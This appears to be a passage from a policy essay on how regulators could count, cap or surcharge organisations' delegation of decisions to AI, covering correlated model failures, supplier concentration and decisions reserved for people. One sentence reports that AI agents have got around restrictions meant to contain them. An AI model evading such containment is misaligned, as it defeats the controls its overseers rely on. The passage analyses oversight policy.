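| Organisation | Share of AI decisions | Share of tokens | Share of AI revenue | Score |
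|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 85% | 21% | 86% | 64% |
| Hospital | 11% | 67% | 14% | 31% |
| Welfare office | 5% | 12% | 0% | 6% |

The scores add up to 100% before rounding. A supervisor with a small staff could reasonably use them to decide where to look first. But if all three organisations doubled their decisions, tokens and revenue, every score would stay the same. If only the lender and the hospital doubled theirs, the welfare office's score would fall from 6% to 3%, even though it still decided 45,000 cases by software. A cap on these scores could therefore limit one organisation's share of the total, but not the total itself.

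The method also depends on exchange rates, although nobody chose them. One percent of each total is 9,450 decisions, 75 million tokens or $2.1m of revenue, and these count equally in the score, so one decision counts as much as about 7,900 tokens or $222 of revenue. These rates would change the following year if, for example, the hospital's files got longer.

A regulator could address this by no longer updating the totals. The Federal Reserve already calculates a second score for the largest American banks with fixed multipliers, so a bank's score can rise even if all its rivals grow equally fast. If a regulator kept this year's totals and all three organisations' figures doubled, their scores would add up to 200%, which would at least show the growth. The drawbacks are that accidental exchange rates become permanent and inflation slowly raises any score based on revenue. The Federal Reserve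 proposed in March 2026 to revise how it calculates the surcharge, according to Mondaq's *Agencies' Capital Proposals Seek To Reduce Regulatory Burden And Extend Capital Relief*.

Mehta proposes a similar label for laboratories, "Systemically Important AI Institution", and would tighten safeguards when these laboratories' combined ECAR grew quickly. But two of the three factors in ECAR are measured relative to the industry's leaders, so the sum could understate the growth.

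### The carbon dioxide equivalent

Different things can have a common unit without having a price. Governments add up their emissions of carbon dioxide, methane and other greenhouse gases in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. They weight each gas by its global warming potential, which is the heat that a tonne of it traps over a chosen period divided by the heat that a tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same period.

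Methane traps much more heat than the same amount of carbon dioxide, but most of it breaks down within a couple of decades, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. A tonne of methane therefore counts as roughly 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years and under 30 over 100 years. Suppose a farm emits 10 tonnes of methane and a factory emits 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The farm's emissions count as 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years, more than the factory's, but only 280 over 100 years, if each tonne of methane counts as 28.

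So this unit can reverse a ranking too, and physics can't determine how much the next 20 years should matter compared with the following 80. Governments settled the matter by agreeing to use 100 years in their official reports. The official weight for methane has since risen from 21 to 25 and then to 28 as the science improved. The unit stayed in use through these revisions because scientists who accept the 100-year period can calculate the weight from measurements, and any disagreements are about the same physical quantity. The two panels that disagreed about triage and benefits have no such quantity to measure.

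Finding an effect that all delegated decisions share would help in adding them up, just as greenhouse gases can be compared by how much heat they trap. By definition, every delegated decision is one that a person would otherwise have made. But this applies equally to a parking permit and a place in the triage queue, so it gives every decision a weight of 1, and the total is the same as the raw count.

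Harm to people is a better candidate. Health economists combine different illnesses in quality-adjusted life years, in which a year of full health counts as 1 and a year of illness counts for less. With enough follow-up data, researchers could estimate how many of these years people lose to late treatment, a missing benefit or a refused loan. But a refused benefit does far more damage to a family without savings, whereas a tonne of methane has the same effect whoever emits it. The weight would therefore be an average over the people affected, and it could change during a recession.

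Like expected loss, this unit would miss dependence on software that makes no mistakes. For the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the shared effect would be people's declining power over outcomes. RAND's metrics are meant to measure this one decision at a time, but the results are harder to add up than emissions. Emissions from a farm and a factory mix in one atmosphere, so their sum corresponds to a real amount of warming, while it is harder to say what a doctor's lost vote and a clerk's lost discretion add up to.

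### When many organisations use one model

When organisations delegate decisions to the same model, one fault can affect them all. A simple sum of delegated decisions doesn't reflect this.

Suppose that 10,000 creditworthy people each apply to three lenders, and each lender's software wrongly refuses 10% of them. That makes 30,000 decisions and 3,000 wrongful refusals, whether or not the lenders make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three refuse the same person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so about 10 people get no loan. If the lenders use one model that makes the same mistakes every time, all three refuse the same 1,000 people.

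Shared faults can also overwhelm a reserve that looks ample. Suppose ten welfare offices each have a 1% chance a year of a software failure that costs $10m to fix, and they keep a joint reserve of $30m. Their combined expected cost is $1m a year, whether or not they share software. The reserve falls short only if at least four offices fail in the same year. The chance of that is about two in a million if the failures are independent, but one in a hundred if a single fault brings down all ten offices together.

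With the shared model, at least one office fails in only 1% of years, compared with almost 10% when failures are independent. A regulator who counted trouble-free years would therefore think the shared model safer.

In practice the offices' errors would probably overlap in part. If n offices have equally variable losses and every pair has the same correlation c, then

variability of the average loss = variability of one office's loss × √(c + (1 − c) / n)

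For 100 offices, the factor is 10% if c is zero and 51% if c is 0.25. If c is 0.25, adding more offices cannot bring the factor below 50%.

Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar floor for losses in the worst cases when many AI agents share a model. They also warn that giving the agents different models may not be enough, because they can still all go wrong together if they defer to one another more in a crisis. The numbers in the paper are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee say estimating the real ones remains an open problem.

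Banks have correlated losses too, since a recession hurts many borrowers at once. The formula for internal models allows for this by assuming that whether a borrower defaults depends on one common factor, roughly the state of the economy, and on the borrower's own circumstances. Michael Gordy, a Federal Reserve economist, showed in 2003 that when there is only one common factor and no single loan is a large part of the portfolio, the capital needed for a loan doesn't depend on the bank's other loans. Regulators can then set a capital requirement for each loan and add them up.

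AI decisions probably have several common factors, at least one for each widely used model. The right weight for the lender's decisions would then depend on which models the hospital and the welfare office used. If all three switched to the same supplier, their combined risk could rise even if none of them delegated more decisions.

### The AI Monoculture Index

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, propose a single figure for this kind of shared dependence in financial markets:

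AI Monoculture Index = adoption × correlation × feedback

Adoption is the share of investment institutions that use AI to trade. Correlation runs from 0, when their systems' errors are unrelated, to 1, when all the systems receive the same signal. Feedback measures how strongly AI predictions change the thing they predict. If AI-driven buying pushes up a price, for example, retraining a model on the higher price may reinforce the prediction that led to the buying. Meng and Chen estimate the three quantities at about 0.70, 0.60 and 0.28, which gives an index of about 0.12.

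Meng and Chen had to infer all three figures. The adoption figure comes from the quarterly filings of American institutions, whose portfolios have become more similar. This is somewhat circular, because AI adoption is supposed to explain that trend. The correlation figure comes from returns, which differed 36% less between pairs of AI-using institutions than between other pairs. The feedback figure is based on how slowly share prices return to estimates of underlying value. They consider it the least certain of the three, since prices would also adjust slowly if investors were simply learning.

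The portfolios became more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, their average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the period to 2022. The average overlap between institutions' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. Other trends, such as the growth of a few very large technology companies, could have pushed institutions into the same shares. Meng and Chen tried to rule out such explanations with several statistical checks, and call the result suggestive rather than definitive.

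In their model, AI makes losses in a crash larger by a factor of

1 / (1 − r), where r = index / price impact

Meng and Chen put the factor r between 0.15 and 0.35, so AI would make crash losses 18–54% larger. They say the index maps directly to r, but the index leaves out price impact, which is how far trading moves a price. If two markets both have an index of 0.12, a price impact of about 0.78 puts one at the bottom of their range and about 0.34 puts the other at the top, so a supervisor who watched only the index couldn't tell them apart.

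The index would work even worse outside finance. The three lenders that share one model have an adoption of 1 and a correlation of 1, but their refusals don't change whether an applicant was creditworthy, so feedback is zero. The index is therefore also zero, even though 1,000 people can't get a loan. The zero makes sense in Meng and Chen's model, where shared errors without feedback make prices more volatile but don't amplify a crash. The loan applicants, however, are harmed by the shared error even without feedback.

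Without the feedback term, the index would be 0 for the lenders with independent errors and 1 for the lenders with a shared model, which is closer to what a regulator would want. The index would still be only a proportion, but it might work as a multiplier on a measure of amount, if such a measure existed.

Regulators could measure the correlation directly when two systems do the same job. They could run 100,000 old applications, with known outcomes, through the software of two lenders. If each system misjudged 1% of them, both would misjudge the same application about 10 times if their errors were independent, and 1,000 times if their errors were identical. Regulators couldn't run the same test on a lender and a hospital, because triage software can't assess a loan application. They could at most record which organisations rely on which model, and check whether those organisations tend to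 have failures in the same week.

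## What a regulator could cap

A list of which organisations rely on which model would help a regulator decide whom to inspect, but it would be a poor basis for a fine. How good a number has to be depends on what happens to an organisation that exceeds it. The table compares five uses of a number with the five tests, starting with the least demanding use:

| Use | Countable | Additive | Comparable | Tied to harm | Hard to lower |
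|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger an inspection | Roughly | No | No | Roughly | Preferably |
| Require disclosure | Yes | No | In one organisation over time | No | Preferably |
| Set a floor or cap in one sector | Yes | Within each organisation | Within the sector | Yes | Yes |
| Charge a surcharge | Yes | Within each organisation | Within the sector | In proportion | Yes |
| Cap the total for all sectors | Yes | Yes | Between sectors | In proportion | Yes |

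A trigger can be crude because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary inspection. A regulator can use several triggers at once without converting one into another. It might inspect any organisation that delegates more than 500,000 decisions a year, or more than 85% of its decisions of one kind. These triggers would catch the invented lender and welfare office but miss the hospital, so the regulator could add any organisation whose software ranks emergency patients. The compute thresholds in AI law and the EU's screening of technology providers are triggers of this sort.

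Disclosure requires a shared definition, but not agreement on how much delegation is too much. A cap requires more of the measure, because an organisation above the cap will look for the cheapest way to get below it. If the lender could halve its figure by setting up a subsidiary, the cap would be useless, so the figures for an organisation's parts must at least add up to its total. Under a surcharge, an organisation pays for every unit, which is fair only if doubling the units roughly doubles the expected harm.

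A cap on the total for all sectors requires every test to be met, because one organisation could delegate more decisions when another delegated fewer. If a law froze the three invented organisations' total at 945,000 AI decisions and the lender returned 5,000 loan decisions to its staff, the hospital could delegate 5,000 more triage decisions. The lender's expected loss would fall by $25,000, while the hospital's would rise by $150,000 or $5m, depending on the dollar value assigned to a life.

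### Meeting a cap without delegating less

If a regulator capped the automated share of benefits decisions at 60% (an arbitrary figure), the welfare office, which is at 90%, would need its clerks to decide 15,000 more cases a year. The office could meet the cap with much less work in two ways. It could log each case a clerk decides as six steps and each case the software decides as one, which gives an automated share of 45,000 / 75,000, or 60%. Or a clerk could sign 15,000 of the software's drafts, which would take 500 hours at two minutes each.

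A standard definition would stop the splitting. If one decision means one outcome sent to a claimant, extra lines in the log don't count. But regulators would need a separate definition for every kind of decision, and someone would have to watch for new tricks, such as replacing a yearly benefit decision with twelve monthly ones.

Nominal approvals are harder to stop. The best defence is probably to count a decision as human only if the clerk recorded an answer before seeing the software's, and to have auditors check a sample. At 20 minutes a case, the 15,000 cases would take 5,000 hours, the work of about three full-time clerks, which may be most of the labour the office hoped to save by delegating the cases.

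An organisation can meet a cap on computation by moving the computation abroad. The hospital could rent a model that runs in another country without its patients noticing any difference. In a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, also called *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) point out that most AI providers are outside the EU, which leaves room for this kind of arbitrage. A regulator could instead count the tokens the hospital uses, wherever the chips are, and check the total against the supplier's bills. But the supplier may be a foreign company outside the regulator's authority.

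Mehta proposes that governments agree on baseline standards, recognise one another's supervision and use export controls to discourage free-riding. Mehta thinks agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would help a great deal. Developers can also evade a fixed training threshold by staying just below it. Mehta would let thresholds move with the industry, so that laboratories find it harder to time releases around them. This conflicts with California's aim of letting developers know before training whether its law will cover them.

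The lender could avoid a cap on revenue from AI-run processes by relabelling some of that revenue. It could describe $60m of its $180m as account service charges and report $120m. Auditors could attribute all the income from a loan to AI whenever software approved it, but the total would then include income from work that people still do. Using the lender's entire income, as bank regulators do for operational risk, would leave nothing to relabel. But that figure wouldn't fall even if the lender gave every decision back to its staff, so capping it would give the lender no reason to do so.

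The remaining candidates need defences too. The hospital could lower its estimate of expected loss by assuming fewer deaths, so a regulator would need to set a minimum, like the output floor for banks' own models. That minimum would overstate the expected loss of a hospital with unusually good software. If the regulator required human review, it would need outsiders to choose flaws to plant as a test of whether reviewers notice them, and these tests take up reviewers' time. If the hospital filled its committee with doctors who always followed the software, a regulator could require them to vote before seeing the software's recommendation, which would slow the decision.

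Evasion is harder when a regulator uses two measures and improving one worsens the other. A regulator could combine the welfare office's automated share with the average time clerks spend on the decisions credited to them. If clerks took an hour over each of their own 5,000 cases, adding 15,000 signatures at two minutes each would cut the average to 16.5 minutes. The office would report a lower automated share, but also a suspicious drop in time. It could still tell clerks to leave each file open for longer, so the second measure supplements auditing but doesn't replace it.

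### Decisions reserved for people

A regulator can avoid much of this by not limiting the quantity of delegation at all. It could list particular decisions that only people may make. For AI companies, Pistillo and colleagues suggest that such a list could include:

- approving a costly training run or scaling up experiments
- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
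- choosing a version of a model as the basis for further development
- approving, delaying or pausing work on the basis of a risk assessment
- retiring or replacing a model

Under one proposal, which is milder than a ban, companies would disclose which decisions they reserve for people, how they make sure those people form their own judgement, and any case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision anyway. Policymakers would draw up a general list so that companies report in the same way. It is not yet clear what companies would put on such a list. Anthropic is considering human approval for certain decisions but has not said which. Epoch AI's list of research tasks includes choosing the next experiment, but not deciding whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

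A regulator can use the list without adding up its entries or comparing them with decisions in a hospital. But the regulator would still have to define a word such as "costly" in dollars or FLOP, and a company could split one large training run into several small ones to stay under the threshold. Companies also have to enforce the list against their own software. Pistillo and colleagues note that agents have already got around restrictions meant to contain them, and that programs for blocking risky actions stop only those that someone has defined as risky.

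The same approach could work at the welfare office, where wrongful refusals cause most of the harm. If 30% of the software's 45,000 decisions were refusals, letting only clerks refuse claims would give them 13,500 more cases, and the software could still grant the other 31,500. The office might then have its software keep asking claimants for more documents instead of refusing them. A deadline for each case would limit this, but the office would need enough clerks to meet it.

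### A minimum number of people in the decision

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle an outcome. The recommendation is for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on what makes a decision legitimate in each area and whether people could reverse it. They suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could measure the make-up of coalitions alongside a system's reliability and security.

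A weak minimum would require every decisive coalition to include a person, so AI systems could never settle a matter alone. A strong minimum would also require that people be able to settle it without any AI system's agreement. The hospital committee with two doctors and one AI system meets both requirements, but it would meet neither if a second AI system replaced one of the doctors. The arrangement in which the clerk can only sign the software's draft or send it back meets only the weak one.

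An inspector can answer these questions with yes or no if the organisation has a clear voting rule. The strong rule seems better suited to the loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues, because a veto does little for someone who wants a different outcome. But the strong rule can be impractical. The equipment that disconnects a faulty power line has to act in a fraction of a second, so in critical infrastructure people might have to decide on the settings in advance instead of on each action.

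### Limits on reliance on one supplier

Bank regulators also limit how much a bank may have at stake with any one borrower or trading partner (a counterparty). The usual limit is 25% of the bank's Tier 1 (core) capital, according to the regulatory tracker *Live Updates* in its summary of Canada's draft rules. *Banks feel chill of exposure from Fed’s SCCL* reports that the Federal Reserve also uses a stricter limit of 15%.

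The small bank from the first section has $40m of capital, so it could lend at most $10m to one borrower. If that borrower repaid nothing, the bank's capital would fall to $30m and its leverage ratio to 30 / 990, or 3.03%, just above the minimum. The limit is meant to prevent one borrower's default from causing the bank to fail.

Mendonca and Baily (2026) propose similar limits for financial firms that rely on a single AI provider. They cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google control about 88% of the market for language models sold to businesses. They don't say what the limit would be a percentage of. It can't be a percentage of capital, since nobody knows how many dollars a firm would lose if its provider failed. A limit on the share of a firm's AI decisions of one kind that come from one provider would be easier to measure, but unlike a limit based on capital, it wouldn't show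 that the firm could survive the failure.

A cap on the share of AI services a firm can take from one supplier might also be impossible to meet. If the cap were 25%, the three largest suppliers could provide at most 75% of the market. The remaining 25% would have to come from companies that now supply about 12%, whether or not their models were good enough. Each firm would also have to test and maintain at least four systems.

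Firms could evade the limit by buying from two suppliers that both resell the same model. Banking rules address a similar evasion by treating connected borrowers as one, and a regulator could do the same for products built on one model. The regulator would need to trace the connections itself. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) explains that a firm cannot see on its own that other firms share its dependency, and cannot fix the problem with its own controls.

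Actually dividing work among suppliers may still not protect the sector. Suppose five lenders use only model A and five use only model B. If a rule then requires all ten to split their work equally between the models, a fault in model A still affects half of all decisions. Each lender is safer because it can keep making the other half of its decisions, but the sector depends on model A as much as before.

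*Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) studies trading algorithms at investment funds and finds that their tendency to move together amplifies the flow of money out of emerging markets. It therefore argues for measuring the diversity of models instead of the size of institutions. Its proposed index would track how closely the funds' positions or forecast errors are correlated, and the acceptable level of correlation would fall when a country's economy weakened. The paper describes diversity as a public good, because a fund that chooses an unusual model makes the market safer for others and may get little in return.

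Mendonca and Baily also want important AI providers to demonstrate backup capacity and real substitutes, as the equivalent of the capital that banks hold. A regulator could apply this to users too. The lender's software decides about 2,200 applications a day, so the lender could show that a second model or its own staff could handle that many. The workload and the backup capacity would both be measured in loan decisions, and an outage would use up the spare capacity. *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* reports that some banks are already looking for alternatives for their own reasons, after temporary US restrictions on foreign use of Anthropic's most powerful models.

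### Surcharges and capital requirements in finance

Banks already hold money to absorb losses, so regulators could charge them for AI risk without inventing a numerator. Cecchetti and colleagues think existing tools are probably sufficient but may need recalibrating because AI increases the speed, scope and scale of what banks do. For example, capital requirements for operational risk should account for more frequent and sophisticated cyberattacks. Rules on large exposures may also need adjusting, since AI can concentrate a bank's exposures but can also improve its control of them.

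They also suggest that supervisors could raise the capital requirement for a bank that uses or oversees AI imprudently. The small bank needs total capital, including its buffer, of 10.5% of its risk-weighted assets, or $31.5m. An extra percentage point would raise this to $34.5m. Nobody would need to count the bank's AI decisions, but the supervisor would choose the increase by judgement, and another supervisor might choose two points. The method also doesn't work for the welfare office, which has no capital.

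Cecchetti and colleagues doubt that such adjustments would be enough to address the concentration of suppliers or the similarity of their models, which may require changes beyond the current framework. One of their ideas is to make AI providers bear part of the losses, much as investors expect hedge fund managers to invest their own wealth in their funds. That would require much clearer rules about who is liable when an AI system causes harm.

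Meng and Chen target similarity directly by proposing capital surcharges for highly correlated AI models. The surcharges would be part of a stress test. Supervisors would compare models in pairs, then simulate a false signal reaching all of them at once and the further price changes that followed. Meng and Chen stress that the recommendation depends on the assumptions in their model. A bank's surcharge might also rise just because a competitor switched to the same software.

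That effect may be justified, because each new user of a shared model can increase the danger to the others. Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker who chooses between attacking a single firm and attacking an AI model that many firms share. Suppose the attacker gains $100,000 from each firm affected, and attacking the shared model costs $5m more than attacking one firm. The shared model becomes the better target once more than 51 firms use it. Each firm that joins after that makes the attack more attractive but doesn't compensate the others for the added risk. In their model, firms therefore spend too little on prevention when left to themselves. They conclude that reducing the shared risk requires limiting dependence on any single model before anything goes wrong.

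A surcharge could make joining a popular model more expensive, but the capital it raised would help only with losses that money can repair. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a reserve cannot undo the theft of a database. They argue that only prevention works against such irreversible harm, for example by making the dangerous action technically impossible.

### Who could collect the figures now

Bank supervisors are in the best position to start, because they can already demand a bank's records and inspect it. The draft *Banks Large Exposures Guideline* (2026) from OSFI, Canada's bank regulator, would have banks report their 20 largest exposures to counterparties covered by the limits, whatever their size. A supervisor could ask for a similar list of a bank's 20 largest uses of AI, with the number of decisions, the supplier and the underlying model for each.

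Supervisors have less power over the suppliers. Bloomberg's *AI Raises Big Tech's Systemic Threat to EU Banks, Watchdog Warns* (2025) reports that Steven Maijoor, head of supervision at the Dutch central bank, sees banks' growing reliance on companies outside Europe as an urgent issue. Britain's regime for critical third parties gives regulators direct oversight of suppliers whose disruption could affect several financial firms, according to Raconteur. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) predicted that the regime would include major AI providers by the end of 2026, bringing them partly within financial regulation. According to Cecchetti and colleagues, DORA, the EU's equivalent, is meant to keep suppliers' services running and does not address the systemic risks that suppliers create.

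Supervisors also need their own staff and tools to check what they receive. In a shorter version of their report, Cecchetti and colleagues warn that authorities could come to depend on the industry's assurances, as they did with complex derivatives before the financial crisis.

In the EU, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine developers that refuse to cooperate. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice have also agreed to send the office safety reports. But a developer may know how many tokens a hospital bought without knowing how many patients the hospital's software ranked.

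American state laws also focus on developers. California requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500m in the previous year, and New York's amended law uses the same figure. The threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, and counting affiliates makes it hard for a large company to avoid the rules by splitting itself up.

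However, the $500m revenue threshold shows almost nothing about delegation, because revenue reflects the developer's size and includes income unrelated to AI. A developer with $400m of revenue avoids the heavier duties even if its model decides millions of benefits cases, while one with $600m has to comply even if its customers use the model only to draft emails.

These laws could still be a way to get better figures. Pistillo and colleagues report that California's Government Operations Agency has recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels. They argue that voluntary access is unlikely to be enough in the long run, because METR's assessment of Anthropic lost, midway through, a planned check of how much computing power the company allocated to safety.

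The largest gap concerns organisations that use AI but don't develop it, such as the hospital and the welfare office. Bank supervisors have no authority over either. Health and benefits authorities could ask for figures, but each would probably choose its own definitions. Once the AI Act's postponed duties apply, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months, but no one will have to turn those logs into a yearly count.

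A single authority that collected all the data would make the figures more consistent, but Mehta warns that a government could abuse that role. It could use safety reports to monitor laboratories' capabilities, force them to cooperate with intelligence services or punish those out of political favour. Mehta's safeguards include legal limits on how officials use the data, collecting as little as possible, and powers that expire unless legislators renew them. These safeguards would matter at least as much for welfare office records, which could reveal private details about claimants.

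### Whether a crude number is better than none

People who accept these difficulties can still disagree about whether to adopt a crude shared number now. Those in favour argue that organisations won't keep good records until someone asks for them. Mehta points out that regulators needed decades of bank reporting before they could measure how the most important banks were connected. The Basel rules have also been revised several times, and Mehta would revise the reporting form for AI at least once a year.

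A crude number can also make officials explain their decisions. Under Basel III, supervisors deciding whether banks need extra capital look at whether credit has grown unusually fast relative to the economy. This indicator can't distinguish a dangerous boom from healthy growth, but supervisors have to address it publicly. Mehta proposes a similar "Capability Surge Index" for AI, based mainly on how fast the leading laboratories' combined ECAR grows, and would leave the final decision to officials.

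The argument against is that people will trust the number too much and organisations will try to lower it instead of reducing the danger. Suppose the welfare office responds to the 60% cap by having its two existing reviewers sign the extra 15,000 drafts. They now handle 24,000 cases in the same hours, so each case gets 8 minutes instead of 21.3. If their catch rate falls from 50% to 10%, they find 24 flawed decisions a year instead of 45. The regulator sees the automated share drop from 90% to 60%, while uncaught flawed decisions rise from 405 to 426.

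The history of bank ratios only partly supports starting with a crude measure. Regulators could correct risk weights because bad loans eventually produced losses in dollars, whereas a wrongly refused claim may never show up in anyone's accounts. A crude measure of dependence on AI would improve only if organisations also ran checks that could prove it wrong, such as having experienced clerks decide a random sample of cases again.

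A cap is also much more likely than disclosure to make organisations act just to improve the measured figure. The welfare office has little reason to arrange 15,000 signatures if its automated share only appears in an annual report, although a minister embarrassed by a newspaper ranking might still ask for them.
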